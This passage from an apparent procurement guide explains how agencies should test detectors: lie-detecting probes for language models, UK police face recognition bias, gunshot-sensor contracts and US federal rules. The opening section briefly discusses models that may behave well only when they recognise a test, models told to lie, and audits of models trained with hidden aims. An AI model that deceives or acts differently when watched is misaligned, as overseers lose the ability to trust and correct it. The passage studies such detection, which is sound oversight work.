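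FAS asks only for a preference in bidding, and Konrad and colleagues would consider internal evidence alongside other tests, so they disagree mainly about how much weight that evidence deserves now. The best argument for examining a model's internals is that it might behave well only when it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell test conversations from real ones. But none of the tools described above has reliably exposed a model that was hiding something, so a preference in bidding would reward vendors for explanations whose accuracy nobody has measured. Internal evidence can justify further investigation or a delay in approval, but agencies still need to test the system on their own task.

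### Claims a buyer could accept

| Vendor's claim | Acceptable today? | Test needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Detects when someone has told this model to lie" | Yes, with good results on that exact model | New honest and dishonest instructions on the agency's own subjects, plus thousands of ordinary answers to measure false alarms |
| "Detects concealment", or another named kind of deception | Provisionally, for that kind only | Examples from people outside the company, with fiction and role-play included |
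| "Helps auditors find hidden behaviour" | As one aid among several | Blind audits with and without the tool, on models with planted behaviours and on normal ones |
| "Explains why the model gave this answer" | Only as a lead | Altering the feature named in the explanation, to see whether the answer changes as predicted |
| "Detects lies in any model" | No | Trained lies with checked beliefs, on every model the agency uses |
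| "Proves that the model is honest" | No | No adequate test exists yet |

For the blind audits, an agency could follow the example of Anthropic, which trained a model to have a hidden aim and had four teams of researchers investigate it without knowing what the aim was.

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for every model, including each of the 13 altered versions, so an agency will probably need a new probe and a new test whenever the developer updates the model.

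The agency should also compare any probe with the cheaper method of having another language model read the tested model's written reasoning. In the tests where models lied on instruction, this method beat Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on most of the 31 models. But on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which do not write out their reasoning, it scored only 52% to 60%, while the probe scored 74% to 84%. A probe is therefore most likely to be worth its cost when a model does not write out its reasoning.

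## Field trials, human reviewers and monitoring after adoption

A laboratory test, even one the buyer controls, measures a tool's performance on prepared items at a fixed threshold. In daily use, staff give it lower-quality material, and managers may change the threshold when it raises too many or too few alerts. The people who are supposed to check its output may also start accepting it without question.

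Essex Police used live face recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software and found that it recognised 89% of the people it should have. The software recognised 50.7% in a trial with actors in Essex, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. Camera positions, lighting and settings may have contributed to the gap.

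### What NPL found in the Police National Database

British police also use face recognition after a crime. An officer submits a still image, often from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and software compares it with about 19 million photos of people in custody. It lists candidates whose similarity scores exceed a threshold. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. They have had the feature since 2013, and the Home Office commissioned an independent test in the winter of 2023.

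For that test, reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory reused photos of 401 volunteers that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photos. In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the gallery, so any candidate returned was wrong. The false positive rate in the table is the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate. The last row comes from 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery.

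| | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, white people | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| False positives, Asian people | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| False positives, Black people | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| False positives, white women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| False positives, Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
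| Detection rate, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was 9.9%, almost 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the figure for white people probably comes from a single false match in about 1,600 searches. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but seven in ten searches for Black women return a wrong candidate. The rates are therefore a better guide than the ratio. The 9.9% is also uncertain because it comes from 60 women, each photographed several times. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 15%, still far above the rate for white women.

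At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software missed 8% of the people it should have found, and it missed Black people more often than white people (13% against 9%).

A false match harms the person whose custody photo appears on the list, not the person on the CCTV. NPL estimated the sex and ethnicity of the people wrongly matched, assuming the faces searched had the same mix as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up about 7% of the faces searched but 27% of the wrong top candidates. White men would make up 69% of the faces searched and 29% of the wrong top candidates.

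Police get different error rates from these in practice. The test photos were sharp and mostly face-on, and the real gallery is about 100 times as large, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. NPL warned that image quality changes the scores, so a threshold that suits good photos may not suit CCTV.

### Who knew about the bias, and when

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office's own tests had already found more false positives for women than for men in 2022, as well as differences between racial groups. Using internal police documents, they also report that police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following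 month after forces complained.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, later reviewed the same events. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the inspectorate said the NPCC told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. By either account, the safer setting lasted only weeks.

The Home Office did not publish NPL's report until 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about it only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

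The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the setting was. But in NPL's table, detection reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where false positive rates also differ widely between groups.

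### The argument about lost leads

Police had a serious reason for lowering the threshold. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer produced a candidate to investigate. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". An unidentified burglar or rapist may offend again, and officers can discard a wrong candidate after a closer look.

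The main question is how many of the lost candidates were the right person. With NPL's photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced detection by about 7 percentage points, which suggests a small loss. CCTV images probably score lower even when the match is correct, so the real loss could be much greater. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many correct matches were lost, because it includes wrong candidates too, and most of the lost candidates could have been strangers.

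According to Biometric Update, inspectors found that police forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the technology. The police may have been right about the leads, but they restored a setting with a known bias without evidence of how many criminals it helped them find.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has since chosen a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia, through a competition that included Home Office tests of the bidders' software. The National Physical Laboratory then ran the algorithm on the same volunteers' photos. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors of either kind at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale.

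That result is much better than Cognitec's, but NPL found the error-free range by looking at the scores of the test photos, so new photos could produce errors inside it. Poor CCTV images might also push the scores of correct matches below the range, which would again give police a reason to lower the threshold. When NPL lowered it until 5% of searches gave a false positive, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the ethnic differences, but it was large enough to rule out chance for a difference between age groups.

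In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police would have to keep to the unbiased settings. In the same letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the committee asked whether forces were still using the old algorithm and how many people they had wrongly arrested. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test had left the first question open, since it allows police to consider changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy".

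In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational testing early in 2026. By November 2026 it was planning to make the new algorithm available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police will by then have known about the old algorithm's bias for more than two years.

### When a person checks the result

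The Home Office's main answer to the bias is that people make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and both must look for other evidence before anyone acts. But NPL did not test these checks, and the Home Office gives no error rate for them. The claim that human review addresses the bias needs testing like any other claim about performance.

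Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after software matched him to CCTV of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited (New Statesman, *Who polices policing AI?*, 2026). One arrest cannot show how often the checks fail, and the national evidence is also limited. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but the inspectorate could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any.

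Inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. A Home Office survey of 779 database users found that about a third did not know or were unsure that a match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence. Nearly two thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year.

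Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement. To measure it, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

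Comparing faces is a different task from reading a scan, and it is hard even without that bias. The software picks the most similar faces from millions, so a wrong candidate usually looks a lot like the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Practice alone therefore does not guarantee skill, though selection and thorough training may help.

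An agency can measure how well staff and the tool perform together by giving staff cases with known answers. Some staff work without the tool, and others see its output, with wrong suggestions included about as often as the tool normally makes them. Staff should not know which cases are tests, because people check more carefully when they expect to be tested.

The share of wrong candidates that operators reject can greatly affect how many reach investigators. Suppose the software returns a wrong candidate in 1,000 of 10,000 searches. Investigators receive 100 wrong names if operators reject nine in ten of these, but 400 if they reject six in ten. A second reviewer helps less than they would if the two judged independently, because both look at the same two similar faces and the second knows that the first accepted the match.

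Human checking also does not remove bias by itself. If operators reject nine in ten wrong candidates from every group, a false positive rate of 9.9% for one group falls to about 1%, and a rate of 0.1% for another falls to 0.01%. Far fewer people are wrongly suspected, but the ratio between the two groups' rates stays the same.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool processes the agency's real work, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. The tool's mistakes therefore harm no one, and its flags can't influence the outcomes that the agency later uses to judge it.

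The licensing office in the earlier example, which receives 40,000 photos a year, would collect about 6,000 in eight weeks. It would record every score, every photo the detector could not process and every outage. Afterwards, people who don't know the scores would check all the flagged photos and a random sample of the rest. If the laboratory test had predicted about 60 flags and the detector raised 240, the office would learn from these checks whether it was receiving more fakes than it thought or wrongly flagging honest applicants more often than predicted.

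Some flags will be right, and the office should not knowingly post a licence to an impostor for the sake of a trial. One person outside the project can review the flags after the clerk has decided but before the licence goes out. The trial still processes real people's faces, so the office needs the same legal basis as for any other use of their data.

British police could have used this method to settle the argument over the threshold. For a few months, the system could have recorded the candidates each setting would return while showing operators only those from the lower threshold, the setting in force. The NPCC could then have counted how many confirmed suspects the higher threshold would have missed and how many unrelated people it would have excluded.

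### A limited live trial

A silent trial cannot show how staff respond to alerts. To learn this, the agency needs a live trial at one site for a fixed period, with written rules for success and for stopping.

The licensing office might run the detector at one branch that receives 200 photos a week and show its output to clerks for a random half of the applications. Colleagues would plant fakes in both halves. Suppose clerks catch 33 of 60 planted fakes without the detector and 48 of 60 with it, an improvement of 25 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 9 to 41. A live trial cannot measure the detection rate without planted items, which is why New York's subway trial of weapons scanners left that rate unknown.

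The comparison group matters too. New Statesman cites figures that a former detective, Mike Neville, obtained from the Metropolitan Police. In the year to March 2025, the force identified people in 10,431 images, 2,126 of them with face recognition software and the rest through human recognition. Neville asks why the money goes to technology instead of staff. These figures are not enough to answer that, because nobody knows in how many of the 2,126 images officers would have recognised the person without the software.

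The success rule should set the smallest improvement worth paying for, the highest acceptable false positive rate and the most staff time the checks may take. The stopping rule has to allow for chance. With 200 genuine photos a week and a true false positive rate of 1%, the branch should expect an average of two false alarms a week. Seven or more would occur in only about one week in 220, so the office could suspend the trial if there are seven in a week. If the true rate were 4%, there would be seven or more in about two weeks out of three. Some events should stop the trial at once, such as a clerk refusing a licence solely because of a flag.

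### Monitoring after adoption

After adoption, staff review the items the tool flags, because those need action. Nobody checks the unflagged items, which include any the tool missed. To estimate how many it missed, the agency also has to audit a random sample of unflagged items.

Suppose the licensing office's detector flags 500 of 40,000 photos in its first year, and checks confirm that 150 of these are fake. Auditors then check a random 1,000 of the 39,500 unflagged photos and find two fakes. The estimated number of missed fakes is 2 ÷ 1,000 × 39,500, or 79. The estimated detection rate is 150 ÷ (150 + 79), or 66%.

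| Result of the audit | Estimated fakes missed | 95% interval | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fakes in 1,000 photos | 79 | 10 to 285 | 66% (34% to 94%) |
| 8 fakes in 4,000 photos | 79 | 34 to 156 | 66% (49% to 82%) |

The smaller audit cannot distinguish a good detector from a poor one. Even if the audit found no fakes, the detector could have missed about 120, by the rule of dividing 3 by the sample size. When fakes are this rare, the office may do better to combine a modest audit with planted fakes throughout the year. The planted fakes measure the detection rate for known kinds of fake, and the audit finds kinds that nobody thought to plant.

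Police can also find missed matches when they identify a suspect by other means. If that person's custody photo was already on file, they can check whether an earlier search failed to return it.

An audit rule does little if nobody enforces it. British police forces must audit 1% of their face searches. According to inspectorate figures reported by LBC, two of the 43 forces in England and Wales audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none.

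For each result, the agency should log the software version, the threshold, the output, the reviewer's decision and what turned out to be true. Without the version and threshold, the agency cannot tell whether a rise in errors comes from the software or from the people using it.

Old software can be as much of a problem as an unannounced update. Police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. That may be true, but NPL did not test the newer version. An agency should compare each new version with the old one on held-back test items before switching. It can do this only if the contract requires the vendor to announce updates.

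### Deciding in advance what ends use

Before adoption, the agency should write down which result will make it suspend the tool, who will make that decision and what staff will do without it. For face searches, the trigger might be a false positive rate above 1% for any group at the threshold in use, in a test large enough to measure it. The person who decides should not be responsible for the number of leads. In 2024 the NPCC responded sensibly to NPL's findings by raising the threshold, but police forces that wanted more matches persuaded it to reverse the change.

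Essex Police last used its live facial recognition cameras on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. Researchers at Cambridge later found the system significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, while NPL found a difference that could be due to chance. A force's written rule should also cover what happens when two good tests disagree, because otherwise the force could cite whichever study suited it. The cautious choice is to keep the tool off until a larger test resolves the question.

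An agency can realistically suspend a tool only if it can still do the work without it. Staff should therefore keep practising the old procedure, and the budget should include the cost of returning to it. Utica's school district could not afford that cost for most of its weapons scanners.

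## Writing the contract

A detector can meet its contract every month and still leave the agency unsure whether most of its alerts are right. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used ShotSpotter, a network of sensors that detects possible gunfire, since 2015. SoundThinking, which runs the network, cites 97% accuracy, and its NYPD contract requires 90%. But police confirmed a shooting after only 13% of the 940 alerts they answered in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024).

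### What the percentages count

When the sensors pick up a bang, software classifies the sound and a SoundThinking employee reviews it, normally within 60 seconds. The company dismisses most sounds. If the reviewer thinks a sound was gunfire, the NYPD receives an alert and sends officers.

Under the contract, ShotSpotter must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and locate it to within 25 metres, with exceptions for silenced guns and very small rounds. That describes a detection rate, but the NYPD and the company calculate something else:

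score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed shootings + misclassified shootings)

A shooting counts as missed if police confirmed it but the sensors did not detect it, and as misclassified if the sensors detected it but the software or a reviewer dismissed it. Every alert counts as a success, even if no one fired a gun.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (contract standard) | All alerts sent | All alerts sent, plus known shootings that produced no alert |
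| 13% (June 2023) | 122 alerts after which police confirmed a shooting | 940 alerts |
| 5% (June 2023) | 47 alerts that police judged unfounded, such as firecrackers | 940 alerts |
| 82% (June 2023) | 771 alerts that police could neither confirm nor rule out | 940 alerts |

SoundThinking (2025) also reports an average monthly accuracy of 94% in New York for 2024, presumably calculated with the contract formula. The company's general figure of 97% has a similar weakness if it counts only errors police report, because police can rarely prove an alert was false.

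The company can raise its score under this formula by sending more alerts. In February 2022 it sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, and police knew of 30 shootings that had produced none, so the score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. With another 165 alerts, all for backfiring cars, the score would have been 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. Nothing in the audit shows that the company sent extra alerts to raise its score. But a lower threshold for sending alerts would catch a few more shootings and add many false alerts, and both would raise the score.

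The formula can also produce a high score when the detection rate is poor. With 940 alerts, ShotSpotter could have missed 104 of the 226 confirmed shootings in June 2023, a detection rate of 54%, and still scored 90%. The real number of known misses was lower, since every borough scored above 90% that month, but a buyer should not sign a contract that a 54% detection rate could satisfy.

Police learn of a shooting that ShotSpotter missed only if a 911 caller or a patrol reports it. SoundThinking says more than 80% of gunfire can go unreported to 911. If that is right, most missed shootings never enter the formula.

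If a borough scores below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the NYPD receives a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. Even if a borough failed every quarter, the NYPD would recover only about 15% of its annual fee. Manhattan fell short in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022, but the penalty began only in March 2022, and the NYPD deducted credits for two quarters of that year. The NYPD gets no credit for false alerts, so the company has a financial reason to avoid misses but not false alerts.

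### What an unconfirmed alert means

The NYPD objects to using the 13% as a measure of accuracy. Police confirm a shooting if they find evidence such as a gun, shell casings, video or a witness, or if someone calls 911 to report it. The NYPD told the New York City Comptroller that the absence of such evidence "is not definitive proof that no crime has occurred". Someone may have fired into the air and driven off. The NYPD's log also records only officers' initial conclusions, so it leaves out shootings that detectives confirmed later.

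The objection is sound, and it means nobody knows ShotSpotter's precision. For June 2023, it could be anywhere from 13%, if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false, to 95%, if all of them were real shootings.

Evidence from New York and Boston suggests that many ShotSpotter alerts were false. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defenders' office that wants New York to drop ShotSpotter, obtained the NYPD's log of alerts through a freedom-of-information request. Police had confirmed 16.57% of 75,266 alerts between March 2015 and August 2024. Around the Fourth of July, alerts rose by 200% to 250% and the share that police confirmed fell. Fireworks probably explain most of that rise, although some people do fire guns to celebrate. BDS also cites an analysis by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, that linked 16% of Boston's alerts to ordinary noises such as fireworks, backfiring vehicles and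 construction.

Confirmation rates differ between cities too. Denver's police found shell casings after 6,672 of 25,217 alerts (26%) from 2020 to June 2026, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). That is about twice the rate in the Comptroller's sample, even though New York also accepts other kinds of evidence. A confirmation rate depends on both the detector and the police search, so the system may work better in Denver, or officers there may search more thoroughly.

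ShotSpotter also finds shootings that police would otherwise miss. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 shootings that police confirmed in June 2023. The true share of unreported shootings is probably higher, because a 911 call is one of the ways police confirm a shooting.

Against that benefit, the auditors estimated that police spent 427 hours that month on unconfirmed alerts, or twice that if two officers answered each one. They also found that officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor shots. The NYPD replied that this comparison leaves out the time a witness takes to pick up the phone. In the auditors' data, an alert reached police 43 seconds after the shot on average, so ShotSpotter's lead measured from the shot is 55 seconds plus the time a witness takes to call, which nobody has measured.

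### The renewal

The Comptroller's office recommended that the NYPD evaluate ShotSpotter more thoroughly before renewing the contract in December 2024. The NYPD refused, saying that there was not enough time and that losing the system could endanger the public. The auditors answered that almost six months remained. The NYPD neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations to adopt a better performance standard and to publish its data. It fairly pointed out that the auditors had criticised the existing standard without proposing a new one. It agreed to keep pressing the company about areas that fall below 90%, and to pay its bills on time.

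In February 2025 the New York City Comptroller declined on procedural grounds to register the NYPD's renewal of its ShotSpotter contract. The original contract allowed a three-year renewal, but the NYPD added an optional fourth year and signed without the legal approvals that changed terms require. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) states that the audit was not a factor, because the office can review only whether an agency followed the procedure. A city auditor can therefore find that a contract uses the wrong performance measure and still be unable to block its renewal for that reason.

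SoundThinking replied that the NYPD had asked for the extra year and that the objection was an easily fixed technicality. It also disputed the claim that the contract had no performance standards or penalties. But the Comptroller had complained that the contract had no penalty for false alerts, and the company's reply did not mention one.

Thirteen days after the refusal, SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The announcement repeats the 90% obligation and mentions no limit on false alerts. SoundThinking's accounts for 2025 include revenue from two three-year NYPD renewals made in the first quarter of that year. The NYPD's policy on using the system, *ShotSpotter* (2026), dates from February 2026. The renewal therefore appears to be in force and is due to end in December 2027.

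### Put both kinds of error in the performance standard

A contract needs separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and the vendor has to meet both at the same setting. If the vendor loses money for only one kind of error, it will gain by flagging more cases to avoid misses or fewer to avoid false alarms.

The police can measure a gunshot detector's misses without relying on 911 calls by firing rounds into a bullet trap at places and times that the company doesn't know in advance. If 30 test shots spread across the coverage area all produce alerts, the police can say with 95% confidence that the system misses at most about 10% of such shots.

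False alarms are harder to measure because most alerts have no known answer. The police could investigate a random sample of unconfirmed alerts more thoroughly, by collecting nearby camera footage and searching again in daylight. Suppose they had done this for 100 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts in June 2023 and found that 30 were gunfire. That would suggest that about 231 of the 771 were real and that precision was about 38%, with a 95% interval from roughly 30% to 46%. Even a thorough search can miss a shooting, so the contract should state how investigators will classify alerts they still can't resolve.

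Someone outside both the company and the police should classify the alerts. Once money depends on the result, the company gains if an unclear alert counts as gunfire, and the police gain if it doesn't. The contract should also name who settles disputes.

### Pay after the acceptance test

An acceptance test is one that a product must pass before the agency pays for it. It prevents the common pattern of paying for a pilot, expanding it and only later asking whether it worked. The NYPD's log of ShotSpotter alerts begins in March 2015. The department expanded from five coverage areas to eight that August, and by June 2023 it had paid $45.4 million.

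The contract should contain the agency's written test plan. A vendor that has to install equipment will reasonably want some money before the test, so the agency can pay for installation and withhold the subscription fee until the system passes. If the system fails a second time, the agency should be able to end the contract without paying for the rest of the term.

Some tools need time to adjust to a new site. According to the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), police staff in Sacramento, California, expected a rival to ShotSpotter, the city's gunshot detector, to misidentify or miss gunfire for about three months after installation. They cited this as a reason to stay with ShotSpotter and skip competitive bidding. An acceptance clause would have put that risk on the rival's vendor, which would not have been paid until its detector passed the acceptance test.

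A renewal should also depend on a new test. If New York's contract had required one, say, six months before it expired, the NYPD could not have argued in 2024 that there was too little time. Sacramento agreed to pay up to $2.65 million through June 2030. The figures its staff gave the city council were counts of alerts with and without a matching call from the public, and only 607 of 4,136 alerts had one. Staff took this to mean that residents rarely report gunfire, but false alerts would produce the same pattern, and the staff report doesn't include the number of alerts police confirmed.

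### Keep the right to test and publish

Some software licences forbid customers from benchmarking a product, or publishing the results, without the vendor's permission. Restrictions like these led Young to leave commercial services out of a comparison of safety classifiers. An agency that agrees to such a term may be unable to test the product after buying it, or to warn other agencies about what it finds.

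A contract can make testing difficult without mentioning benchmarks. Sacramento's agreement with SoundThinking contains several such terms.

| Term in Sacramento's agreement | Effect | Change to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The alert data are the company's trade secrets | The city needs consent or a legal duty before it gives the alerts to outside researchers | The city may share the data with testers and publish results |
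| No outside contractor may have access to the service without the company's written agreement | The company can turn away a tester | Consent in advance for any tester who doesn't sell a competing product |
| The city may not connect the service to other systems without consent | The city may be unable to run another detector alongside and compare outputs automatically | An exception for testing |
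| The company guarantees that the software substantially matches its own documentation, and disclaims fitness for a particular purpose | The company promises a product that meets its specification, which may not suit the city's use | Error limits that apply to the city's use |

Vendors have reasons for such terms. A careless tester may use the wrong settings or an old version and then publish a misleading score, and detailed results can help people evade a detector. To reduce the risk of a misleading score, the contract can give the vendor the test plan and two weeks to comment on a draft, with its comments printed beside the results. The vendor must not be able to edit or delay the report, as Evolv did with its laboratory report. To avoid helping people evade the detector, the agency can publish error rates but withhold details that would show an attacker what gets through.

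The contract should give the agency the right to test the tool at any time during the contract term, without notice, using test items the agency chooses. This right should also override any terms that staff accept by clicking a box when they first log in. In Sacramento's agreement, an addendum about ShotSpotter prevails over the main contract where the two conflict. An agency should find out which document prevails in its own agreement and put its testing rights there.

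An agency with the right to publish results may not use it. The NYPD had tracked ShotSpotter's results since 2015, but BDS says it never disclosed this before the office's request. The NYPD told the auditors that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret them. The department could reduce that risk by publishing confirmed, unfounded and unconfirmed alerts separately, with an explanation of each. A fixed publication date in the contract would prevent officials from delaying publication until the results look good.

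The US General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for many federal agencies, drafted a contract clause for AI in March 2026 and revised it in June. Agencies elsewhere may want to borrow its wording, but a draft gives no one a right to test until it is part of a signed contract. A buyer should check that any version it uses covers detectors as well as chatbots, and allows testing on the agency's own material and publishing the results. A general right to evaluate an AI system may leave unclear whether the agency can measure false alarms with its own data, and what happens if the results are bad.

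### Get the logs and notice of changes

The contract should entitle the agency to the logs it needs for monitoring, including a record of what the tool did not flag. New York's police receive only the sounds that ShotSpotter's reviewers pass on, so they can discover a wrongly dismissed gunshot only when other evidence of the shooting turns up. An independent listener with access to the dismissed recordings could check a random sample. Sensors can record voices, so the contract should limit who may hear the recordings and how long anyone may keep them.

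SoundThinking may modify its service in Sacramento at its own discretion. It must give 30 days' notice only before removing or disabling a major feature. A new classifier that flags twice as many sounds would leave every feature in place, so the company might not notify the city.

A better clause would require notice of any change that could alter the tool's outputs, including changes to the threshold and the training data. For a service like ShotSpotter, where people make the final decision, it should also cover changes to the reviewers' instructions. The agency could then retest the tool before switching to the new version. Vendors that serve all their customers from one system may be unable to keep an old version running for each of them, but they can offer the new version on a test account for a few weeks before the switch. Vendors can install urgent security fixes immediately, with a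 test afterward.

### Agree in advance on disclosure to courts

A prosecutor who relies on an alert may have to explain it to a defendant, and by then it is too late to negotiate with the vendor. Sacramento may disclose SoundThinking's confidential information if a court order or the law requires it. But the city must first notify the company in writing so the company can ask a court to prevent the disclosure, and a defendant could wait in jail during that dispute.

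The agency can avoid much of this delay by having the vendor consent in the contract to disclosure to both the defence and the prosecution. The consent should cover test reports, known faults, the version and threshold in use, and the logs and recordings for the case. The vendor should also agree to supply a witness who can explain how the tool produced the result. If the vendor has genuine trade secrets, such as source code, it can ask the court to restrict who sees them.

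### Be able to leave

Sacramento's agreement has a good termination clause. Either side can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason or facing a penalty, and the city gets back the unused part of its annual fee. A city with this clause can act on a bad test result without proving that the vendor broke the contract.

The vendor can end the contract on the same 30 days' notice, which may be too short for an agency to replace a tool it uses every day. The agency should ask the vendor to give longer notice and to provide copies of the agency's logs in a format that other software can read. Without those logs, the agency cannot compare a replacement with the old tool.

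Denver is letting its ShotSpotter contract run out and plans to phase out the system by the end of 2026, starting with the areas that have the fewest alerts. It will then invite bids for updated technology. Removing the sensors gradually gives the police time to adjust. It also lets them compare response times and recovered evidence between the areas that lose the sensors first and those that still have them, which would help show what the next system needs to do. Areas with few alerts may differ from the rest in other ways, so choosing the first areas at random would make the comparison fairer.

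A small agency may have little power to change a vendor's standard terms, especially if it has already decided that no other product is suitable. If it can get only two changes, it should ask for the right to test the tool at any time and the right to end the contract without penalty. It can then discover a bad update or a rising false alarm rate itself, and stop paying if the vendor won't fix the problem.

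## What procurement and disclosure rules require

A vendor can refuse to change its contract for one small buyer, but it has to accept a rule that binds all its buyers. How much protection such a rule gives depends on whether it requires testing before use, an independent tester, a stated standard to pass, and public results. None of the rules described here requires all four for every detector.

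### The federal memoranda of April 2025

Two 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget apply to most US federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. Neither binds cities or school districts, so New York's gunshot sensors and Utica's weapons scanners are not covered. Both also exclude national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing rules.

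M-25-21 requires testing only for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists uses it presumes are high-impact. For law enforcement, these include identifying suspects, matching faces, applying digital forensic techniques and detecting weapons or violent activity. The list also covers access to government buildings and risk assessments of foreign visa applicants. It has no separate entry for detectors of AI-written text, so an agency has to judge each use of them by its effects.

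Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If it has no access to the vendor's code, it can query the tool and observe the outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back, though the second option gives the vendor control of the test.

The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data and likely effects. An independent reviewer, who works for the agency but had no part in developing the AI, then comments on it. The comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official can sign even if the reviewer objects. The reviewer's independence is limited because they have the same employer as the people who want the tool. They can also complete the review by reading documents, without repeating any test.

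The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets no error limits. An agency must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not "performing at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate. It could measure a false positive rate of 10%, record it and keep using the tool. It must publish a yearly list of its AI uses, but OMB does not require it to publish the impact assessment or the test results.

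OMB memo M-25-22 gives the buyer more control over testing. When agencies compare proposals, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must let the agency evaluate the tool regularly, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined, which should resemble the data in real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. But OMB also allows the vendor to do the testing "when most appropriate", if the agency monitors it closely and gets detailed results.

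These purchasing rules apply to contracts that agencies advertised from about the end of September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts. They exclude common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, so they might not cover a deepfake checker built into a video-meeting program.

### Three ways around the testing rules

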